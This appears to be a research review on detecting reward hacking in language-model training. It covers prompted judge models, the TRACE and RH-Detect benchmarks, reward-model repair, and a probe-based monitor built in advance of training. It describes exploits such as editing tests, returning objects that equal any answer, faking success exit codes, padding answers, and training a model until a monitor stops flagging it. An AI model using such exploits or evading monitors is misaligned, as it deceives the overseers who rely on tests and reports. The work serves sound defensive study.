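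The alarm didn't lead to an early correction. OpenAI saw the first increase in goblin mentions in November 2025, but the increase didn't look especially worrying. After a larger increase with GPT-5.4, the company found that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI retired the setting in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it showed the same tendency.

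To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets checked, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the answers with those words higher. The habit also spread to answers without that personality, probably because training reused some of the model's own outputs as examples. The comparison linked the change to a particular reward, which word counts alone couldn't do.

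The reward was meant to encourage playful language, so whether the goblins were an exploit is still a matter of judgement. The same difficulty arises with ordinary vocabulary. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies words that models use much more after training on human feedback, and finds that people prefer texts containing more of them. A reward model that favours those words therefore predicts people's choices correctly. To call this overuse an exploit, a developer would also have to show that the words don't make the answers better.

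## Detectors built to recognise exploits

The third premise of the pessimistic argument is that correcting the proxy in time depends on novelty detectors. This is false if exploit detectors can give the warning instead. An exploit detector needs a way to distinguish earning the reward from doing the task, which can come from a written definition of exploitation or from labelled examples.

### Prompted models as judges

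The simplest exploit detector is a language model with a prompt. Quan and colleagues gave six models the text of a task and a response to it, and asked how likely it was, from 0 to 100, that the user would want the response flagged as a reward exploit. The models received no examples or extra training. They judged 5,021 responses from six public sources, about half of them exploits, for less than $5 per model.

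| Model | AUROC | Honest responses wrongly flagged | Accuracy on style gaming | Accuracy on four sources | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 95% | 96% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 95% | 96% | 83% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 91% | 92% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 91% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 66% | 74% | 83% |

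The sixth model, Grok 4.1 Fast, also reached 0.960, but it became unavailable before the researchers could test it on MALT.

These error rates would make the better judges useful in practice. Gemini's figures imply that it caught about 89% of the exploits. If 100 of 10,000 responses were exploits, Gemini would catch about 89 of them and wrongly flag about 220 honest responses, so roughly 29% of its flags would be correct. The novelty detector in the earlier illustration, with an AUROC of 0.78, raised about 7,000 false alarms when it caught 95 of 100 outliers.

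Style gaming is the category closest to subtle exploits in prose. It covers responses that add length, keywords or superlatives to raise a score without improving the content. The four stronger models classified 91% to 95% of these examples correctly, but the task text often made them easier to classify.

About 41% of the responses come from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset whose prompts state how the answer will be scored. One prompt asks for a recommendation letter and says that the score depends partly on how many positive words it contains. The exploiting response fills the letter with superlatives. A judge given the scoring rule can check for excess positive words. In ordinary training, no prompt states that the reward model overrates lists or apologies, so a judge would have to recognise the padding without that hint.

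The test also leaves out flattery. RH-Detect includes sycophancy only as multiple-choice questions, which the six models did not judge.

MALT and TRACE consist of long records in which a model uses tools over many steps. The four strongest models with full coverage were 10.7 to 15.9 points less accurate on these records than on the other sources. They caught a smaller share of the exploits, by 25 to 28 points, and this caused most of the loss in accuracy. The records differ from the other sources in length, format and kinds of exploit, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these made detection harder. GPT-5 Nano was more accurate on MALT and TRACE than elsewhere, but it is a poor detector overall because it flags a third of honest responses.

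The best judge, Qwen Flash, did not depend heavily on the reasoning that some models write before they answer. On a fixed set of 800 responses, removing this reasoning lowered its AUROC only from 0.977 to 0.950, while showing it only the reasoning lowered it to 0.645. For a smaller Qwen judge with 4 billion parameters, removing the reasoning raised AUROC from 0.779 to 0.849. Developers therefore have to test a judge with the same input that it will get in use.

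### Why TRACE looks so much harder

Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) had reported far worse results nine months earlier in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They built TRACE, a set of 517 coding sessions averaging 26 messages. The model exploits the way its work is checked in 268 of them and works honestly in the other 249. GPT-5.2, the best of six models, scored 45% when it saw one session at a time and 63% when it compared sessions in groups.

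These scores are macro F1 scores, although the paper sometimes wrongly describes them as the share of exploits caught. The F1 score for a class combines the share of items labelled as that class that belong to it with the share of items in the class that are labelled correctly. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for exploits and for honest sessions. With TRACE's mix of sessions, a detector that flagged nothing would score about 33%, and one that flagged at random would score about 50%. A detector with no false alarms would score 45% if it caught 12% of the exploits, and 63% if it caught about 35%.

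RH-Detect includes all 517 TRACE sessions, and its judges did better on them. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a cheaper model than GPT-5.2, must have judged at least 68% of them correctly, even if all its errors on MALT and TRACE combined were on TRACE. A macro F1 of 45% corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 57%, so the sessions alone can't explain the low score.

The prompts probably explain some of the difference. Deshpande and colleagues asked models to compare sessions and find outliers, which makes little sense when there is only one session. Their prompt also defined exploits through examples such as edited tests and hard-coded outputs, while TRACE counts needlessly slow algorithms and padded comments as well. Quan and colleagues used a broader definition and asked for a probability. Nobody has run both prompts on the same model to measure the effect.

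How researchers obtained the exploits also matters. In School of Reward Hacks, GPT-4o wrote short answers that openly game a stated measure. For TRACE, Deshpande and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write whole sessions in which the exploit emerges gradually and is "subtle enough to require multi-turn examination". They also aimed for honest sessions that took effort to recognise as honest. Three software engineers then checked the results.

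In many of the exploits that the judge models missed, the user had accepted the work or the coding agent had openly admitted its shortcomings, and the judge treated either as a sign of honesty. Judges also tended to call bad code poor engineering rather than exploitation, which is partly a disagreement about what counts as an exploit.

Models were worse at explaining exploits that depend on meaning than mechanical ones. When a model flagged a session correctly, the researchers checked whether its description matched the kind of exploit. Models scored 0.6 to 0.95 on mechanical exploits such as editing tests, but only 0 to 0.4 on meaning-based ones such as padding code with comments or taking the solution from hints in the task. The human reviewers did well on both. These scores don't measure how often models miss meaning-based exploits.

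Every model did better when it compared sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 34 points when it judged ten sessions together, because on single sessions it had no false positives but missed most exploits. Models also identified the type of exploit more accurately when 90% of a group was honest than when 25% was. The honest sessions seem to act as reference data, as they would for a novelty detector, but the judge also has a description of which differences matter. Reinforcement learning often samples several answers to each prompt anyway, so developers could make these comparisons without generating more answers.

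### What labelled exploits add

Labelled exploits can supply the direction that a novelty score lacks. In the earlier example, an answer has D = 768 features and an exploit shifts one of them by s = 3 standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance, fitted only to ordinary answers, has an AUROC of about 0.56. Suppose a developer also has m pairs, each with one exploit and one ordinary answer, and tests along the average difference between them. Each feature of that average has a noise variance of 2/m, so the AUROC is roughly

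Φ(s · c / √2), with c = s / √(s² + 2D/m),

where c measures how well the estimated direction lines up with the true one. Twenty pairs raise the AUROC to about 0.75, and a hundred raise it to 0.90. But if a new exploit shifts a different feature, this test scores about 0.5, slightly worse than the novelty detector.

HARVE, the method that Liu and colleagues published with RewardHackBench, uses such directions to repair a reward model instead of flagging answers. In these models the score is r = w · h, the sum of an answer's features h weighted by w. The repair has four steps:

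1. Choose the three or four kinds of exploit that the reward model handles worst, with about 20 training pairs for each.
2. Keep the pairs in which the reward model scores the exploit above the sound answer.
3. For each kind, average the difference in features between the exploit and the sound answer. This gives one direction per kind.
4. Replace w with w − αPw, where Pw is the part of w that lies along those directions and α sets the strength of the repair.

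With α = 1, moving an answer along one of these directions no longer changes its score. The chosen values of α ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so they reverse the old preference.

The second step matters because many attempted exploits don't earn a higher reward. When Liu and colleagues averaged over all the pairs, the resulting directions had almost no overlap with the reward weights. The overlap was clearly positive when they used only the pairs in which the exploit had earned a higher reward.

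Across eight reward models, the average share of test pairs in which the sound answer scored higher rose from 62% to 86% on the targeted kinds. On the untargeted kinds, the average rose only from 80% to 81%, and the share fell on three of the models. Liu and colleagues report a targeted gain of 21.1 points and an improvement on untargeted kinds for every model, but the figures above come from their own results for the individual models.

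The repaired models also gained about 5 points on RM-Bench, a separate test covering chat, code, mathematics and safety. This is weak evidence of transfer, because half of the average gain came from one reward model and the researchers used RM-Bench when choosing α. They didn't train a language model against a repaired reward model, so nobody knows whether further optimisation would find other exploits.

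Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) report a more direct test of transfer in an appendix to *U-Space*, a paper about uncertainty. They took 100 matched pairs of prose answers from School of Reward Hacks, covering 33 ways of cheating. They fed both answers in each pair through a language model and recorded its internal state at the end of each answer. The average difference between the exploits and the genuine answers gave a direction, which they translated into the model's vocabulary. The top words included "joke" and "fake" for Magistral, and "ironically" and "bizarre" for Gemma 4.

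They then built a detector from just the top 15 words, with a thousand common English words as the opposite pole. To test it on unseen ways of cheating, they left out every pair that used one of them, rebuilt the detector from the remaining pairs and scored the omitted ones. AUROC was 0.914 to 0.969 across three language models, compared with about 0.6 for answer length alone.

The detector was best at recognising answers that read as absurd, such as those with strings of jargon or a sentence telling the judge to award a high score. It was worst at recognising plausible invented citations and excessive politeness. Braun and colleagues conclude that it is "blind to exactly the cheats that do not look strange". A detector trained on exploits can therefore come to rely on strangeness and, like a novelty detector, be weak on subtle exploits. This detector's success on unseen methods is stronger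 evidence of transfer among strange-looking exploits than of transfer to ordinary-looking ones.

### Transfer to unfamiliar sources

Quan and colleagues tested transfer on a larger scale by fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer whether a response was an exploit. They trained on five of their six sources and tested on the one left out:

| Source left out | AUROC before fine-tuning | AUROC after |
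|---|---|---|
| Jozdien (code and literary questions) | 0.745 | 0.984 |
| MALT | 0.881 | 0.937 |
| Countdown-Code (number puzzles) | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| TRACE | 0.716 | 0.742 |
| Matonski (computing tasks) | 0.977 | 0.982 |
| School of Reward Hacks | 0.869 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.859 | 0.895 |

Labels improved detection on five sources but worsened it on School of Reward Hacks, which supplies many of the prose exploits. Most of the other sources concern programming, so the detector may have learned signs of cheating that are specific to code. After fine-tuning, the model also made some of its mistakes with much more confidence, which would mislead a developer who used its scores to decide what to review.

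Scores fell even further when the format changed. A detector trained on free-form responses scored 0.997 on new responses from the same sources but 0.445 on multiple-choice questions, down from 0.587 before training. One trained on multiple-choice questions scored 0.999 on that format but 0.492 on free-form responses. Outlier exposure on images was similarly limited, working best when the training outliers resembled those in the test.

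Without fine-tuning, the larger Qwen 3.5 Flash averaged 0.943 across the six sources, higher than the small model after training. The two differ in both size and method, but the result suggests that a capable model given a written definition may detect unfamiliar exploits better than a small one trained on a few thousand labels. Another training method, reinforcement learning with rewards for accurate probabilities, avoided the loss on School of Reward Hacks, but it raised AUROC there by only 0.018, which was not statistically significant.

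### A detector prepared before the exploits appear

If developers had to wait for a model to produce exploits, they would often get labelled examples too late. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, built a detector before reinforcement learning had taught the model to cheat. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, which writes Python programs in an environment with known flaws in its tests. A program can exploit these flaws by returning an object that equals any answer it is compared with, ending the test process with a success code, or altering the test report.

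They prepared the detector as follows:

1. A different language model wrote examples of reasoning and solutions. In some it used an exploit, in some it considered one and rejected it, and in others it solved the problem without considering one.
2. The original GPT-OSS-20B, which hardly ever cheated, read these examples while the researchers recorded its internal states.
3. They trained a small network to compress the states up to each token into a short list of numbers, called a macrostate, that predicts the next macrostate. One of those numbers also had to indicate whether the text was carrying out an exploit.
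4. They froze the network and used it to monitor a version of the model that reinforcement learning had changed.

The researchers call the approach Representational Effective Theory, or RET. On 553 responses from the changed model, it separated exploiting tokens from other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995. That figure somewhat overstates the detector's performance, because the test left out ambiguous passages, such as those in which the model only considers an exploit. The detector flagged a whole response if at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7. This rule caught every response labelled as an exploit and raised 14 false alarms.

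Ten of the 14 false alarms contained passages about exploits. In one, the model decided in its reasoning to cheat but stopped before writing a program, so the check of final answers found no exploit. Some of the false alarms were therefore reasonable warnings.

RET did better than two simpler detectors trained on the same examples, a linear probe and a score based on the difference between average internal states. Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used RET to guide training. They repeated the reinforcement learning, penalising the tokens RET flagged and withholding the test reward from heavily flagged responses. Exploitation stayed near zero for 720 steps, twice the original length, and more of the answers to new problems passed the tests honestly than after unguided training. The linear probe guided training about as well as RET.

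These results are a strong reply to the third premise, because the warning was ready before the exploits appeared. But the researchers knew all three exploits in advance and described them in the examples, so the detector didn't have to recognise an unforeseen kind of cheating. Each exploit is also mechanical and obvious to a programmer who reads the code. Ustaomeroglu and Qu list sycophancy among the behaviours that still need testing.

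How long a detector keeps working can also depend on how training uses it. In another set of runs, the researchers trained the language model directly to lower the detector's score. By step 720, the detector no longer flagged known exploits fed through the trained model, because the model's internal states had changed. When they applied the penalty through the reward instead, RET still caught nearly all of these exploits. The distance penalty used with InfoRM raises a similar concern.

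### When recognising an exploit takes expertise

A prompted judge can recognise an exploit only if it can tell that the task has not been done well. This is easy when the exploit is an edited test, but finding the missing step in a persuasive argument may take as much expertise as writing a correct argument.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well models judge quality in a field where answers are hard to check. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for research on AI safety, and experienced researchers scored them. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points out of five. Other researchers would pick the same proposal as better in an estimated 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did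 so in 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general benchmarks for AI agents.

Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how directly each one answered it. This is worrying for exploit detection, which often means choosing between two answers that both seem to address the same prompt.

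TASTE is indirect evidence, however, because none of its proposals were produced by optimising against a reward, and its labels record researchers' preferences, not whether the research would succeed. A reader commenting on the forum version of *TASTE* also objects that neither the researchers nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

Many exploits are easier to check than a research proposal. A judge with access to a legal database wouldn't have to assess the quality of an argument to find that a case it cites doesn't exist. But a database can't show whether an answer needed a caveat it left out, and omitting justified caveats was one of the exploits that most often fooled reward models in RewardHackBench.
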